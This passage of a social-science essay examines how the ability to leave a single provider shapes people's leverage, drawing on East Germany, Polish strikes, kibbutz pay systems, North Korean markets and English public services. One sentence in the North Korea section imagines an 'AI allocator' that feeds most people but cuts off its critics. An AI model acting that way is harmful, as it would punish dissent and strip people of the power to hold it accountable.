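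Once the government had fallen, the people who had risked the most lost influence. New Forum, the best-known opposition group, wanted to reform East Germany as a separate state. In the election of March 1990, most voters chose parties that promised quick unification, and the alliance that included New Forum won 2.9 percent. Pfaff calls reunification a collective exit from socialism. By voting for it, East Germans could leave their provider together without moving.

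### Polish strikers who stayed

Poland had no equivalent of West Germany, a richer neighboring state that would take in any East German as a citizen. Poles could travel more freely than East Germans, and many went abroad, but a shipyard's workforce could not credibly threaten to emigrate. Polish workers nevertheless won more by protesting than East Germans did before 1989.

In December 1970, after a rise in food prices, soldiers and police shot strikers on Poland's Baltic coast and killed more than forty. The government still withdrew the increase a few weeks later, when textile workers in Łódź struck. It tried to raise prices again in 1976 and backed down within a day. When strikes over meat prices spread in the summer of 1980, the workers of the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk locked themselves in the yard instead of marching through the streets, where troops could fire on them. On August 31 the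 government agreed to allow independent trade unions. Solidarity, the union that resulted, soon had nearly ten million members in a country of about 36 million.

The government needed the strikers' output because it owed Western lenders more than $20 billion and relied on exports such as coal and ships to earn the money. The workers gained nothing by leaving, but their employer could not do without them and they could act together. Gehlbach's model allows this case, while Clark and colleagues' game rules it out. The workers also had some independence from the state, since the Catholic Church offered meeting places and private farmers, who owned about three-quarters of the farmland, supplied some of the food.

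In December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law. It interned thousands of activists and put mines and major factories under military discipline, and its police shot nine miners dead at the Wujek colliery. It then offered interned activists passports to leave, much as East Germany had been easing discontent by letting critics go. The government needed its workers as much as before, but for the time being it could force them to work. Force did not revive the economy, however, and new strikes in 1988 helped bring the government into talks with Solidarity. In June 1989 Solidarity won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest.

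A comparison with Poland also helps explain why dissent in East Germany was so weak for so long. Polish critics of the government mostly stayed in Poland, where they could work together for many years, while East German critics often ended up in West Berlin. But Poland also differed from East Germany in its Church and its private farms, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference in dissent was due to emigration. Poland also fits poorly with Pfaff's claim that protesters need an outside trigger, unless the Polish pope's visit in 1979 counts as one.

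### A place to go and a provider that loses

Emigration gives leverage to those who stay only if another country lets people in. The eighteenth-century French statesman Turgot predicted that America's openness to immigrants "will oblige the European governments to be just and enlightened". But mass emigration from Sweden ended when the United States introduced immigration quotas in the 1920s. East Germans had a stronger guarantee of entry because West Germany treated them as citizens. Hungary's decision to let them cross into Austria would have meant little if no country had been willing to take them.

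For emigration to give people leverage, the provider must also lose something when they leave. Swedish landowners needed farmhands and East Germany needed doctors, but East Germany gained when pensioners and critics left, and it was paid to release prisoners. The total number of emigrants is therefore a poor measure of their leverage unless we know who they were. Karadja and Prawitz expect elites to respond less urgently to emigration in present-day autocracies that depend on natural resources.

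A provider will not necessarily improve even when people have somewhere else to go and their departure harms it. In 1961 West Germany would admit East Germans, and their emigration was badly hurting the East German government, which responded by building the Berlin Wall and posting armed guards. The Wall prevented mass emigration only as long as other communist states guarded their own borders too. By mid-September 1989 East Germans were leaving through those states, although the Wall was still standing.

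## The Israeli kibbutz, where members could leave but owned little

An Israeli kibbutz is a village whose members pool their work, property and income. Anyone could leave, unlike the doctors East Germany kept behind a wall, but people who left gave up their share of everything they had helped to build. Members also governed the village by voting, which refugees at Kakuma could not do. A kibbutz is a mild version of a single provider because it is small and voluntary, but we can use it to compare the influence people get from a vote with the influence they get from being able to find a job elsewhere.

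### A village that supplied everything

Young socialists from Eastern Europe started the first kibbutz, Degania, in 1910, and most of the others date from the 1930s and 1940s. By 1995 Israel had 268 of them, most with between 200 and 600 members. In the classic form, members ate in a common dining hall and lived in kibbutz-owned houses. The kibbutz provided medical care, schooling and support in old age, and until the 1970s it housed children apart from their parents. All earnings went into one fund, and everyone got an equal budget from it, whatever their job.

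The economist Ran Abramitzky quotes the kibbutz bylaws in the 2007 working version of *The Limits of Equality*. Members had to hand over all their labor, income and assets, and the kibbutz assigned their jobs. Nobody could claim a share of the common property, even if the kibbutz dissolved.

Members governed the kibbutz through a meeting, and elected officials carried out the meeting's decisions, according to Infoplease's *collective farm* entry. Members were also one another's neighbors and workmates. A Degania veteran recalled that when one man shirked, nobody said a word to him, but the atmosphere at dinner made him leave the next morning. Members who argued against the majority may have felt similar pressure, though we can't tell from Abramitzky's data how often it kept them quiet.

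Leaving was legal, and Israeli cities were open to anyone who wanted to move. But people who left got only a modest sum, and they couldn't expect an inheritance, because their parents owned nothing either. Most of those who went were between 20 and 40, and hardly anyone went after 45. (Philosophers dispute how much people must be able to take with them before a right to leave is a real one.)

For many years the kibbutz also limited what members could earn elsewhere. It discouraged them from getting the national high school diploma and did not let them go to college. By the 1970s they could study subjects the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been useful anywhere in Israel.

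### How shared property kept people in

Equal pay is a form of insurance. Young founders did not know who would fall ill or turn out to be bad at their work, and equal sharing protected all of them. Once people find out how much they could earn, those who could earn the most have a reason to leave.

Abramitzky's model shows how common property can hold them. Suppose each member hands over assets worth $K$ at the start. Half of the members will later be able to produce 10 and half only 6, whether they stay or go. Under equal sharing everybody gets $8 + K$. Those who leave take their ability with them but lose $K$, so the productive half stay only if $8 + K$ is at least 10. In general, with productivities $\theta_H$ and $\theta_L$, equal sharing keeps everyone in if

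$$K \geq \frac{\theta_H - \theta_L}{2}.$$

| Shared wealth per member | Equal share | Would the productive stay for it? | Best arrangement when people can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | Yes | 11 for everyone |
| 1 | 9 | No, they can get 10 outside | 10 for the productive, 8 for the rest |
| 0 | 8 | No | 10 for the productive, 6 for the rest |

In the middle row, the less productive members lose 1 because the others can leave. If nobody could leave, everyone would get 9. People who did not yet know which half they would be in would prefer a guaranteed 9 to an even chance of 10 or 8, so they would agree in advance to ban leaving, though the more productive half would later regret it. By the same reasoning, any government that wants equality has a reason to close its borders.

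The model leaves out shirking, and it assumes that members who stay gain the assets a departing member leaves behind. In a kibbutz with debts, those who stay are instead left owing more, since people who leave presumably escape their share of the debt.

### The debt crisis and the people who left

Until the 1980s kibbutzim guaranteed one another's debts and kept living standards similar, so in effect every member had a stake in the wealth of the whole movement. In the decade before 1985 they borrowed heavily to enlarge apartments, so that children could move in with their parents, and to pay for industry, dining halls and swimming pools. Inflation made the loans easy to repay. Then in 1985 the government halted inflation with very high interest rates and linked loans to the cost of living, which left many kibbutzim with debts they could not pay. After negotiations that began in 1989, a new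 board ended the mutual guarantee, and each kibbutz had to live on what it had left.

A 1994 classification of 204 kibbutzim shows how unevenly the crisis had hit them. Thirty-one were still strong, 42 had suffered somewhat but needed no help, 104 could expect to repay their debts eventually, and 27 could not repay without assistance.

*The effect of redistribution on migration* (Abramitzky, 2009) examines who left, using a sample of Israelis linked between the 1983 and 1995 censuses. All kibbutzim still shared equally in those years. Of 1,577 kibbutz members aged 21 to 54 in 1983, 343 (22 percent) had left by 1995. Having at least a high school education raised the chance of leaving by about 10 percentage points, and having a highly skilled job raised it by more than 8. People in low-skilled jobs were 9 points less likely to leave. Once in the city, the leavers earned more than similar people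 who had always lived there.

Skilled people leave villages everywhere, but those who left kibbutzim were more skilled than other rural Israelis who moved to cities. A smaller share of people left kibbutzim than left other rural areas, as we'd expect if common property made leaving harder. The few city people who joined a kibbutz had earned about 20 percent less than those who didn't, even though kibbutzim screened applicants.

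Kobi Braude (2019), in a review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, cautioned against generalizing from these years, which include the worst of the debt crisis, when the most people had reason to leave. The census also does not show which kibbutz a person lived in, so Abramitzky could not check directly whether skilled people left poor kibbutzim fastest.

### Which kibbutzim gave up equal pay

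From the 1990s, many kibbutzim paid members partly by what they earned. By the early 2000s, 39 still shared everything equally, 64 had introduced some differences in pay, and 110 had adopted a "safety net" system, in which a large part of a member's budget depended on her own earnings and the rest was shared. Three had stopped sharing almost entirely, and about 40 were still debating.

Abramitzky (2008), the published version of *The Limits of Equality*, reports that wealth strongly influenced which pay system a kibbutz chose. In the 2007 version, which covers 184 kibbutzim, one standard deviation more wealth raised the chance of keeping equal pay from about 14 to 26 percent and lowered the chance of adopting the safety net system from 57 to 36 percent. While all the kibbutzim still paid equally, the wealthier ones had slightly lower exit rates. Each step up on a four-point credit rating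 was associated with an exit rate about 0.6 percentage points lower, compared with an average of about 6 percent.

Abramitzky argues that a kibbutz's losses depended largely on luck, such as when it had taken out its loans. If so, comparing rich and poor kibbutzim comes close to an experiment. But some of the losses came from expanding too fast, and a kibbutz that managed its money badly may also have been bad at keeping its members for other reasons.

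The possibility of exit therefore put pressure on the collective. A kibbutz that underpaid its engineers lost them, and in the few kibbutzim that changed their pay early, in the mid-1990s, fewer people left afterwards. According to Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, Kibbutz Negba had not gained a new member for 15 years, but its membership nearly doubled after it reformed. These concessions benefited members with good prospects elsewhere, though, at the expense of their less productive neighbors.

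### What ideology added

Many members stayed because they believed in equality, which is loyalty in Hirschman's sense. Abramitzky measured this belief by how people voted in national elections and by their kibbutz's federation. After allowing for wealth, belonging to Artzi, the federation most committed to socialism, raised a kibbutz's chance of keeping equal pay from 13.5 to 23 percent, nearly as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in wealth did.

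Abramitzky concludes that wealth mattered more than ideology. Wealth alone accounted for 14 percent of the variation in pay systems, ideology alone for 6 percent, and the two together for 17 percent, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Ideology is also harder to measure than wealth. In the average kibbutz, 90 percent of voters still chose socialist parties in 1996, so votes hardly distinguish one kibbutz from another.

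Kibbutzim with more socialist voters did not lose fewer people, so loyalty does not seem to have worked mainly as what Gehlbach calls a tax on exit. More likely, committed members voted to keep equal pay when others proposed ending it.

Later generations were born into the kibbutz instead of choosing it, and each was less committed than the one before. Between 1984 and 2003 the socialist vote in the average kibbutz fell by 17 points, and the kibbutzim where it fell most were the least likely to keep equal pay. The pay changes may have partly caused the fall in the vote, since many of these kibbutzim had already made them by 2003. Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022) describes a study by Abramitzky and colleagues in which members came to favor markets more after their kibbutz reformed, while their support for helping the poor did not fall.

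Artzi's lead has since disappeared. A survey of cooperative kibbutzim at the end of 2025, by Shlomo Getz and Hana Goldemberg of the University of Haifa, found that 11 percent of former Artzi kibbutzim still shared equally or nearly so, compared with 12 percent in the larger and less socialist federation. Ideology delayed unequal pay at some kibbutzim by a decade or two.

### The vote and the outside job

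Members of rich and poor kibbutzim had the same vote, and since Israel is small they could look for work in the same cities. But they differed in how much they would lose by leaving, and they ended up with different pay systems. The vote alone was not enough to preserve equal pay once shared wealth no longer kept the most productive members from leaving. Poor kibbutzim may also have adopted unequal pay because they hoped it would make people work harder, or because their debts had discredited the old system.

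Older members are a better test, because they had votes but could hardly start again in the city. Abramitzky found that kibbutzim with a higher average age had less equal pay, even though pay by earnings would leave older members worse off once they stopped working. He suggests that they depended on the work of the young and feared losing them more than losing equal pay. However, the link is weaker and no longer statistically significant with his broadest measure of wealth. Some kibbutzim may also have had a high average age because their young people had already left.

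If Abramitzky is right, older members voted for a system they disliked because other members could leave. Voting on how to divide a common fund gives people less power when those who pay into it can leave.

The vote still seems to have protected less productive members. In the game by Clark and colleagues, a citizen who can't gain by leaving wins nothing, and these members were in that position. Yet even under the safety net system, kibbutz members paid far more into the common fund than they would have paid in Israeli taxes, and only three kibbutzim ended sharing altogether. The state may be partly responsible, because a public committee formed in 2003 said a kibbutz could choose its own level of sharing but had to keep a minimum of mutual support.

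Members without good prospects elsewhere therefore probably had a safety net largely because of their votes, and the labor market probably kept it modest. This is an inference from how pay systems changed. Nobody seems to have counted how often members spoke up at meetings and got what they wanted, so there is little evidence on everyday complaints over housing or work assignments.

### Fewer cooperative kibbutzim, and richer ones

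At the end of 2025, 33 kibbutzim still counted as cooperative, or 12.5 percent of the total, down from 39 five years earlier. Four of them had decided to change, and another eight were debating it. Most of these 33 have also moved away from the classic form:

| Practice in the 33 cooperative kibbutzim | Number |
|---|---|
| Members pay for meals in the dining hall | 21 |
| Members pay for electricity | 19 |
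| Members may buy a private car | 25 |
| Members pay for water | 7 |

All the kibbutzim with equal pay still serve lunch in a dining hall, except for two kibbutzim of educators, which never had one. Many of the kibbutzim with unequal pay, known as "renewed" kibbutzim, have closed theirs.

Kibbutzim as a whole are doing well. Tomer Padova (2026), writing in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports figures from the kibbutz movement's forthcoming yearbook. The kibbutz population has nearly doubled since 2005, and most kibbutzim have long waiting lists. The share with more than 100 million shekels of their own capital rose from 20 percent in 2009 to 39 percent in 2024.

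On Abramitzky's account, growing wealth should make equal pay easier to sustain, yet the number of equal-sharing kibbutzim keeps falling. One possible explanation within his model is that equal pay depends on wealth relative to the gap in what members could earn outside, and Israel's technology industry has widened that gap. Seven of the 33 have also begun assigning shares of the common assets, or of the income from them, to individual members. Wealth that members own individually may no longer give them a reason to stay. The religious kibbutzim don't fit the simple version of the theory either. They escaped the debt crisis, and six of them were still cooperative at the start of 2020, but only three were by the end of 2025.

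In seven of the 33, called "interwoven", new members live under the renewed system while existing members keep the old terms unless they choose to switch. Getz and Goldemberg counted four of these in their survey for 2024, a year earlier. This gives newcomers, who could easily go elsewhere, the pay they want. It also spares the veterans, who had the most to lose from unequal pay and had the votes when the kibbutz adopted the arrangement. Because nobody new can join on the old terms, Getz and Goldemberg expect the equal-sharing group to shrink until the whole village is a renewed kibbutz.

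## Private markets in North Korea after state rations failed

Some North Koreans fled to China, but millions more stayed home and stopped depending on the government for food by buying it from one another. Haggard and Noland (2010), in *Political Attitudes under Repression*, call this "a kind of quiet exit from the system". Kibbutz members, by contrast, had to move away to stop depending on the common fund. Buying food privately also did not require another country to let anyone in. It is less clear whether it gave people any more power over the government, and it may have made them less likely to protest.

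### Rations and famine

North Korea came closer than East Germany to having a single supplier of everything. The government began rationing food in 1946 and by the early 1960s had eliminated almost all private business. Its Public Distribution System sold grain to townspeople at very low prices, in amounts that depended on age and job, while farm workers got a share of the harvest. People needed a permit to travel. The government also classed families as "core", "wavering" or "hostile" according to their supposed loyalty, and used these classes to allocate schooling and jobs.

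The ration system depended on cheap Soviet supplies, including fertilizer. These stopped when the Cold War ended, and by the mid-1990s the government could no longer supply the rations. Haggard and Noland estimate that the famine of 1994 to 1998 killed between 600,000 and 1 million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. Radio Free Asia's *Broad survey of escapees indicates worsening quality of life in North Korea* mentions estimates of more than 2 million.

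Those who survived often did so by trading. They sold home-grown vegetables, household goods and equipment they had taken from idle factories. Most of the traders were women. According to *Market Activities & the Building Blocks of Civil Society in North Korea* (Hastings, Wertz and Yeo, 2021), this was because state firms had shed many of their female workers, and married women did not usually have to report to a workplace. Men still had to turn up, even when the factory had no work or food for them.

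The government tolerated the markets and in July 2002 formally recognized them. By 2017 there were 387 official markets with room for more than 600,000 stalls, about one for every forty people. Estimates of how much they supplied vary with the method and the people surveyed:

| What the estimate measures | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the food economy that ran through markets | 47% | Haggard and Noland's central national estimate, 2007 |
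| People who relied mainly on markets for food | over 60% | Haggard and Noland's refugee surveys |
| People whose whole household income came from private business | nearly half | 300 refugees, 2008 |
| Average share of family income earned informally | 69%, up from 39% | Defectors of 2016–2020, compared with those before 2000 |

The last row comes from a South Korean government study of 6,351 defectors, which The Independent reported in 2024. More than 72 percent of the recent arrivals said they had never received state rations. Every row but the first describes people who left the country, most of them from the northeast, where the famine was worst and the Chinese border is close. The national figure of 47 percent is therefore probably the most reliable for the 2000s, and even that means the state had lost about half of its control over food.

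### What refugees said about the government

Haggard and Noland wanted to know whether trading changed people's politics. With a colleague, they surveyed more than 1,300 refugees in China in 2004 and 2005, and in November 2008 they surveyed 300 more in South Korea. Their book *Witness to Transformation* (2011) draws on both surveys.

The 2008 survey asked people to rate statements about North Korea, as of the time they left, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements described increasingly dangerous behavior: that people joke about the government, complain about it, speak freely about the leader Kim Jong-il, or organize against the government. These statements were about people in North Korea generally, not the respondents' own behavior.

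The refugees thought very badly of the government, and 87 percent disagreed that it was improving. Far fewer said that people expressed or acted on this dislike. No more than 45 percent of any departure group said people joked about the government, and fewer than 40 percent said people complained. Even in the last group to leave, only 8 percent said people spoke freely about Kim, and a similar share knew of anyone organizing.

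Refugees whose households earned more of their income in the market were more likely to say that people joked about the government and that restrictions were tightening. In their 2011 book, Haggard and Noland also link trading with following foreign news, judging the government more harshly and telling others so. Between 28 and 29 percent of respondents said that traders were starting to organize to protect their interests, a high share for a country without independent unions.

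Trading and dissent are linked, but the reason is unclear. Trading may make people critical, or critical people may be more willing to trade. Traders also meet more people than factory workers do, so they may hear more jokes. Police harassment may also explain the link. Noland (2011) found that people who took part in markets had a 50 percent higher arrest rate, and in the 2008 survey people detained by the political police were also more likely to report jokes and complaints.

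Refugees are a biased sample, because they disliked their lives enough to risk a dangerous escape. In the 2008 survey, 63 percent were women, and 65 percent came from two northeastern provinces that hold about 23 percent of the population. Nearly 30 percent had spent more than five years abroad before they reached South Korea, so their memories of life in the North were more than five years old. Haggard and Noland used national statistics to estimate how a representative group would have answered, and got much the same results. This corrects for region, occupation and class, but not for whatever made one person leave while a neighbor stayed.

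The bias also affects what refugee surveys can show about protest. If markets make life bearable for some people, those people are less likely to flee and so less likely to be surveyed. The surveys could therefore miss many of the people whom trading had made less likely to protest.

### The currency reform of 2009

As the economy recovered, the government tried to take back control. In 2005 it announced that rations would resume in full and banned grain sales in the markets. It then barred most men from trading, and later younger women too. Traders mostly found ways around these rules. On November 30, 2009, the government replaced the currency and limited how much old money people could exchange, which wiped out much of the traders' savings.

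The government replaced the currency, the won, at a rate of 100 old won to 1 new one, and gave people a week to exchange at most 100,000 old won each. According to Radio Free Asia's *Apology Issued for Currency Gaffe*, that limit was worth less than $40 on the black market. A factory worker with 80,000 won could exchange all of it, while a trader with 1 million could exchange only a tenth, and the rest became worthless. The government also banned foreign currency, which many traders used, and closed the markets.

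Prices soared, and the state shops had too little to sell. The Tech's *North Korea apologizes for currency change blunder* (2010) relayed reports from Seoul websites with sources inside the country. The reports described starvation in some towns, a rally by elderly veterans, and arguments between women and the soldiers who were trying to shut the markets.

The government then retreated, at least partly. It raised the ceiling, to 150,000 won in cash according to one report. At that limit, the trader in the example could have kept 15 percent of her money instead of 10. South Korean media said that Kim Jong-il had dismissed the official behind the reform, and Hastings and colleagues write that the government executed him. On February 5, 2010, Premier Kim Yong-il reportedly apologized at a meeting in Pyongyang for causing "great pain to the people". By then or soon afterward, the government was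 again allowing foreign currency and open markets.

Foster-Carter (2010), in *North Korea*, called this "a complete, humiliating government U-turn". He cited a Party order, described by the South Korean Buddhist charity Good Friends, that told local authorities not to interfere with food sales "until central distribution is running smoothly". But the Wilson Center (2010) noted that the premier had told markets to keep to state-set prices.

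The currency exchange is beyond doubt, and so is the return of the markets, since traders went on working in them for years. The ceiling is less certain, because the terms reached the outside world through press reports, which put the later limit anywhere from 150,000 to 500,000 won. Reports of the apology rely on unnamed sources. The newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* quoted one, and the Yonhap news agency carried the same story. An American diplomatic briefing in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2010) credits news of an apology to Good Friends, by way of a *Chosun Ilbo* article dated February 3, two days before the meeting. Either the premier apologized more than once or one of the dates is wrong.

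The evidence for protests is the weakest part of the record. Haggard and Noland, writing that March, mentioned only "scattered news reports" of market women protesting. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul who studies North Korea, told Radio Free Asia he was skeptical about riots. Angry arguments at market gates seem likely enough, but nobody has shown that there was a nationwide wave of protest.

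### Why the government backed down

If the reports are broadly right, people with no vote, no courts and no right to leave made one of the world's most repressive governments reverse a policy within about ten weeks. Protest may have worked because traders had independent means, because many people shared a grievance, or because the government needed the markets.

The traders' independent means do not explain much of the protest. The currency reform had just destroyed their savings, and unlike the Gdańsk strikers, they had no union or church behind them. Some still had stocks of rice and could refuse to sell them for money they no longer trusted. Refusing to trade is not a protest, though it may have worried officials more than the shouting did.

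A shared grievance probably explains why people spoke up. Like the sudden rise in water charges that Schoppa discusses, the reform hit nearly everyone at once, including veterans and market women, who had little else in common. But anger doesn't explain why the government gave way, since it held perhaps 100,000 to 200,000 political prisoners and had shown that it could stay in power despite being hated.

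The best explanation for the reopening is that the government needed the markets. It had closed them without enough grain to replace them, and the reported Party order followed an official review of food shortages across the country. Many officials also lived on bribes and fees from trade. With shops empty, the government might have had to reopen the markets even if no one had complained.

The government's concessions also fit this explanation. It restored the markets, which it needed, but apart from the higher ceiling there is no sign that it returned the savings, which only the traders needed. Ko Yong Hwan, a former North Korean diplomat, told Radio Free Asia that the premier had apologized for how officials carried out the policy, not for the policy itself. Protest may have sped up the retreat or helped officials who already wanted one, but the government seems to have retreated less because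 of voice than because it found that it could not yet do without its competitors.

Traders moved away from the won. Hastings and colleagues report that by 2019 traders in some markets did most of their business in Chinese yuan, even for basic food.

### Trading instead of protesting

Trading can also take the place of protest. Someone who can't get rice from the ration office can demand it, at great risk, or buy it from a neighbor. The political scientist Jorge Domínguez argued that black markets in Castro's Cuba made riots over shortages less likely.

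For *North Korea's Shadow Economy*, Dukalskis tested such ideas by interviewing 35 defectors in 2011 and 2012. He asked mostly about what they had seen and done, because their opinions of the government were almost all bad. He found little political talk in the markets. A woman who had run a restaurant in Wonsan until 2010 never heard her customers discuss politics. Another trader remembered a man in a market in the late 1990s who blamed Kim Jong-il for the country's condition, and the people around him physically silenced him. People talked about politics with family and old friends. One woman said she would take about a month to decide whether a new acquaintance was safe to talk to.

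This is compatible with Haggard and Noland's surveys. Both studies found almost no organizing, but jokes among friends can spread through a market even if no one there is willing to act together.

Officials had reasons to keep the markets going. An illegal butcher told Dukalskis that he had bribed a policeman with a leg of pork, and that officers he regularly bribed warned him before crackdowns. A clothes trader gave cigarettes to the railway police along his route and thought he was safe because "this is just business, it is not against the government". Official markets charged for stalls. Rich traders lent money to state firms and often had relatives in the Party.

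Nearly everyone broke some rule, so the police could arrest almost anyone they chose, and traders had good reason to avoid attracting attention. Traders and officials depended on each other, but unequally. Officials as a group needed trade to continue, but any particular trader was as easy to replace as the competing groups in Mohseni's model.

Researchers can't determine from interviews how many protests trading prevented, because fear of the police also prevents protests. A parallel economy does not always keep people quiet. In the Soviet Union it supplied dissidents with typewriters and copying machines, and in Poland private farms helped feed a population that went on strike. Those countries had dissident circles or a Church that could put the supplies to political use, and North Korea had nothing comparable. Some North Korean traders still defended their livelihoods. Defectors told the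 news site Daily NK that vendors argued with officers during crackdowns around 2010 and 2011, and in late 2012 the government reportedly reopened a customs post on the Chinese border after its closure caused discontent.

### Grain returns to state shops

Under Kim Jong-un, who took over when his father died in 2011, the markets grew at first. Around 2019 the government began testing state grain shops, and the pandemic gave it a chance to go further. It closed the Chinese border in January 2020 and amended the grain law in 2022 to give the state authority over sales. Around January 2023 it banned the sale of rice and corn in markets, and officials tore down the grain stalls.

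ASIAPRESS, a Japanese news agency whose contacts in North Korea use smuggled Chinese phones, traces how the shops developed in *North Korea's Economy Through a Large-Scale Price Survey (3)* (2026). In 2021 a household could buy about ten days' worth of grain a month at two-thirds of the market price. After the ban the shops still had too little grain, and farms and factories kept selling it secretly. Supplies became steadier in 2025, and Ishimaru and Kang (2026) found that sales in two northern cities in January were about double those of a year before.

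The government now concentrates on the farms that used to supply the markets with grain. Jeon and Kang (2026), also writing for ASIAPRESS, describe inspection teams living in the villages and guard posts at the village entrances. Farm workers get their bonus for extra output in cash, because grain could end up with private buyers. One contact said a ten-ton harvest is divided roughly into three tons for the state, four for nearby factories under state-arranged contracts, and three for running the farm.

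Since these changes, one contact said, people in the towns had begun to hoard less and to see their wages as the way to buy food, and "it's hard to find unemployed people now". In the markets' best years, state jobs paid almost nothing, and many workers found ways to avoid them. Shops where workers can buy food with their wages bring them back to workplaces where the state can watch them.

The new system is more a monopoly on sales than a revival of rations. It charges close to market prices and makes a profit, whereas the old system provided grain free or almost free. ASIAPRESS says most ordinary people now complain mainly that food is for sale but they can't afford it.

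Sources disagree about how complete the monopoly is. Researchers who spoke to Daily NK (2026) think the shops supplement private markets rather than replace them. They credit the improvement to a good harvest in 2025, note that the shops sell mostly corn, and say that richer families still buy better rice privately. Some poor families buy state rice, resell it and live on cheaper corn. ASIAPRESS gets its reports from the northern provinces, where controls may be tighter or rice scarcer. In both accounts, the state sells much more grain than before, and private grain trade continues.

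Nobody has reported a retreat like that of 2010. This supports the idea that the government gave way then because it could not supply the towns itself, though the two cases are not fully comparable. The ban on grain sales came in stages and did not take anyone's savings overnight, so the whole population never had the same grievance on the same day.

People still complain, within limits. ASIAPRESS's *This is going too far!* (2026) describes a farm woman near Hoeryong who set out on October 14, 2026 to take 30 kilograms of corn to her daughter in town. Anyone moving more than 15 kilograms needs permission. She had it, but soldiers at a checkpoint took the corn anyway. She appealed to the city's Party committee, and six days later its legal department began investigating the soldiers' unit. Like the appeals at Kakuma, her complaint asked the authorities to follow their own rules. Complaining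 about the 15-kilogram limit itself would have been far more dangerous.

### What the traders depended on

Much of what the markets sold came from the state they competed with. Some grain came from private plots, but some was diverted from farms, army stores and foreign aid. Clothes and electronics came over the border from China. The government controls the farms and the border, so it can cut off both sources, and since 2020 it has largely done so.

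Traders also needed officials who would ignore the trade, or a way to hide from them. Bribery worked well as long as the local policeman gained more from allowing trade than from stopping it. Permanent inspection teams and soldiers at the checkpoints make it harder to rely on one friendly officer, although the new guards can presumably take bribes too. Vendors can hide small goods such as forbidden films under the counter, but they can't hide enough food to supply a town.

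The markets had customers because the state had failed to feed people. As state shops improve, people have less reason to risk buying elsewhere, and traders lose the business that kept them going. A parallel economy beside an AI allocator would also weaken if the allocator supplied people well. If the allocator fed most people reliably but cut off its critics, those critics would need traders just as badly as people under an incompetent allocator, but there might be too few other customers to keep any traders in business.

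## Choice among public services in England

North Korean traders competed with the state, whereas many of the providers competing for patients and pupils in England are funded by the same government. A patient who dislikes one doctor can often register with another, and the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) covers both. It isn't obvious whether leaving a doctor but staying in the NHS counts as exit in Hirschman's sense.

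British governments have made companies compete for public contracts and have also let users choose between providers. Dowding and John (2008), in *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, separate who produces a service from who pays for it. When a council invites companies to bid for its waste collection, residents have no say in which one empties their bins. They can only complain to the council or vote it out. The Conservative governments of Margaret Thatcher and John Major mostly promoted this kind of competition, and Tony Blair's Labour government added more choice for users, for example of which hospital to attend. Even then, users can have less choice than they appear to, since two hospitals may hire their nurses and cleaners from the same contractor.

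### Warren's case for choice

Democratic theorists have mostly considered how to give people more voice. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that they have neglected exit, which can provide "low-cost, effective empowerments, particularly for those without voice".

The argument is that everyone can speak in a town meeting, but being heard in a country of millions takes education, time and organization, and officials who run services listen most closely to the professional associations and unions they deal with every day. Rich people can avoid bad services by paying for private schools and doctors. Poor people can neither make themselves heard nor pay to leave, so they put up with what they get. Warren's remedy is to use public money to give everyone the kind of exit that rich people already have. A parent could take a voucher to another school, and a patient could take one to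 another clinic, so schools and clinics would have a reason to find out what people want before they leave.

Warren's proposal differs from letting a market develop alongside public services, which would help only people with money. It also addresses a weakness in Hirschman's reply to Milton Friedman, because being free to state a view is little help to a parent if nobody at the school wants to listen.

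Schoppa, who argues that providers are less responsive when exit is possible but difficult than when it is easy or impossible, has two objections to vouchers. One is that no clinic depends much on a single patient, especially if another soon takes that patient's place. The other is that people won't travel far for most services. Parents don't want to send small children across a city to school, and in many areas one chain owns most of the hospitals. Vouchers would then give people a choice between two or three providers, which may be enough to stop them from organizing but not to make any provider improve.

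The first objection depends on whether providers have spare capacity. A clinic that is paid for each patient loses little when one leaves but a lot when a hundred do, and it can't know in advance which complaints will be followed by many departures. If it has a waiting list, it loses nothing, because others take their places. Popular providers are the most likely to have waiting lists, so they may have the least reason to worry about losing patients.

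### Three ways out and three ways to speak

Keith Dowding and Peter John, two British political scientists, ran the most thorough test of these ideas in public services. They surveyed an online panel run by the polling company YouGov every year for five years, beginning in the mid-2000s. In the first round, 4,067 of the 9,500 people they invited took part. The panel covered the whole United Kingdom and was somewhat older than the population, with a smaller share of homeowners. Their book, *Exits, Voices and Social Investment*, came out in 2012.

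Dowding and John thought earlier researchers had lumped together kinds of exit and voice that work differently. Simmons (2012), reviewing their book, says they divided exit into three kinds. People can move house to an area with better services, pay for a private provider, or switch from one public provider to another. Dowding and John also divided voice into three kinds: complaining about one's own problem, voting, and acting with others, for example by signing a petition or joining a march.

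The kinds of exit available depend on the service. A patient can switch doctors without moving house, but residents cannot choose a different supplier of street lighting or policing for their own street. Their only exit from those services is to move, and people rarely move over street lighting.

Simmons adds a kind of exit that these categories omit, in which people stop using a service without replacing it. People who give up on seeing a doctor, for example, have in a sense left, but they have no alternative. When there is only one provider, this may be the only kind of exit available.

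### What people did when they were dissatisfied

Dowding and John found that dissatisfied people complained more. The correlation between satisfaction and complaints in the first round was −0.25, so satisfaction accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in complaining (the square of the correlation). Its correlation with collective action was −0.09, which is less than 1 percent of the variation.

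About 79 percent of both the most dissatisfied and the most satisfied people had voted in local elections, compared with 73 percent of those in the middle. People vote to protect services they like as well as to express dissatisfaction. Once Dowding and John allowed for age, income and education, satisfaction with the council's services did not predict who voted.

Dissatisfied people were not much more likely to leave. The correlation between being unhappy with state secondary schools and using private ones was 0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. Unhappiness with services barely predicted plans to move. Dissatisfied people expected to move farther. Of the most dissatisfied, 22 percent thought they would go more than 60 miles, compared with 8 percent of the most satisfied. But each of those groups contained fewer than 150 people, and people also move long distances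 for other reasons, such as work.

The first round also shows how each way out related to each kind of voice:

| Way out | Complaining | Voting | Acting with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to move house | No link | Less likely | No overall link |
| Planning to move to another council's area, compared with moving within the same one | Slightly more likely (correlation 0.07) | No link | More likely to attend public meetings and demonstrations |
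| Using private schools or health care | No link | No link | No link |
| Wanting to go private but unable to afford it | Mixed results | No link | Slightly more likely for schools, no link for health |

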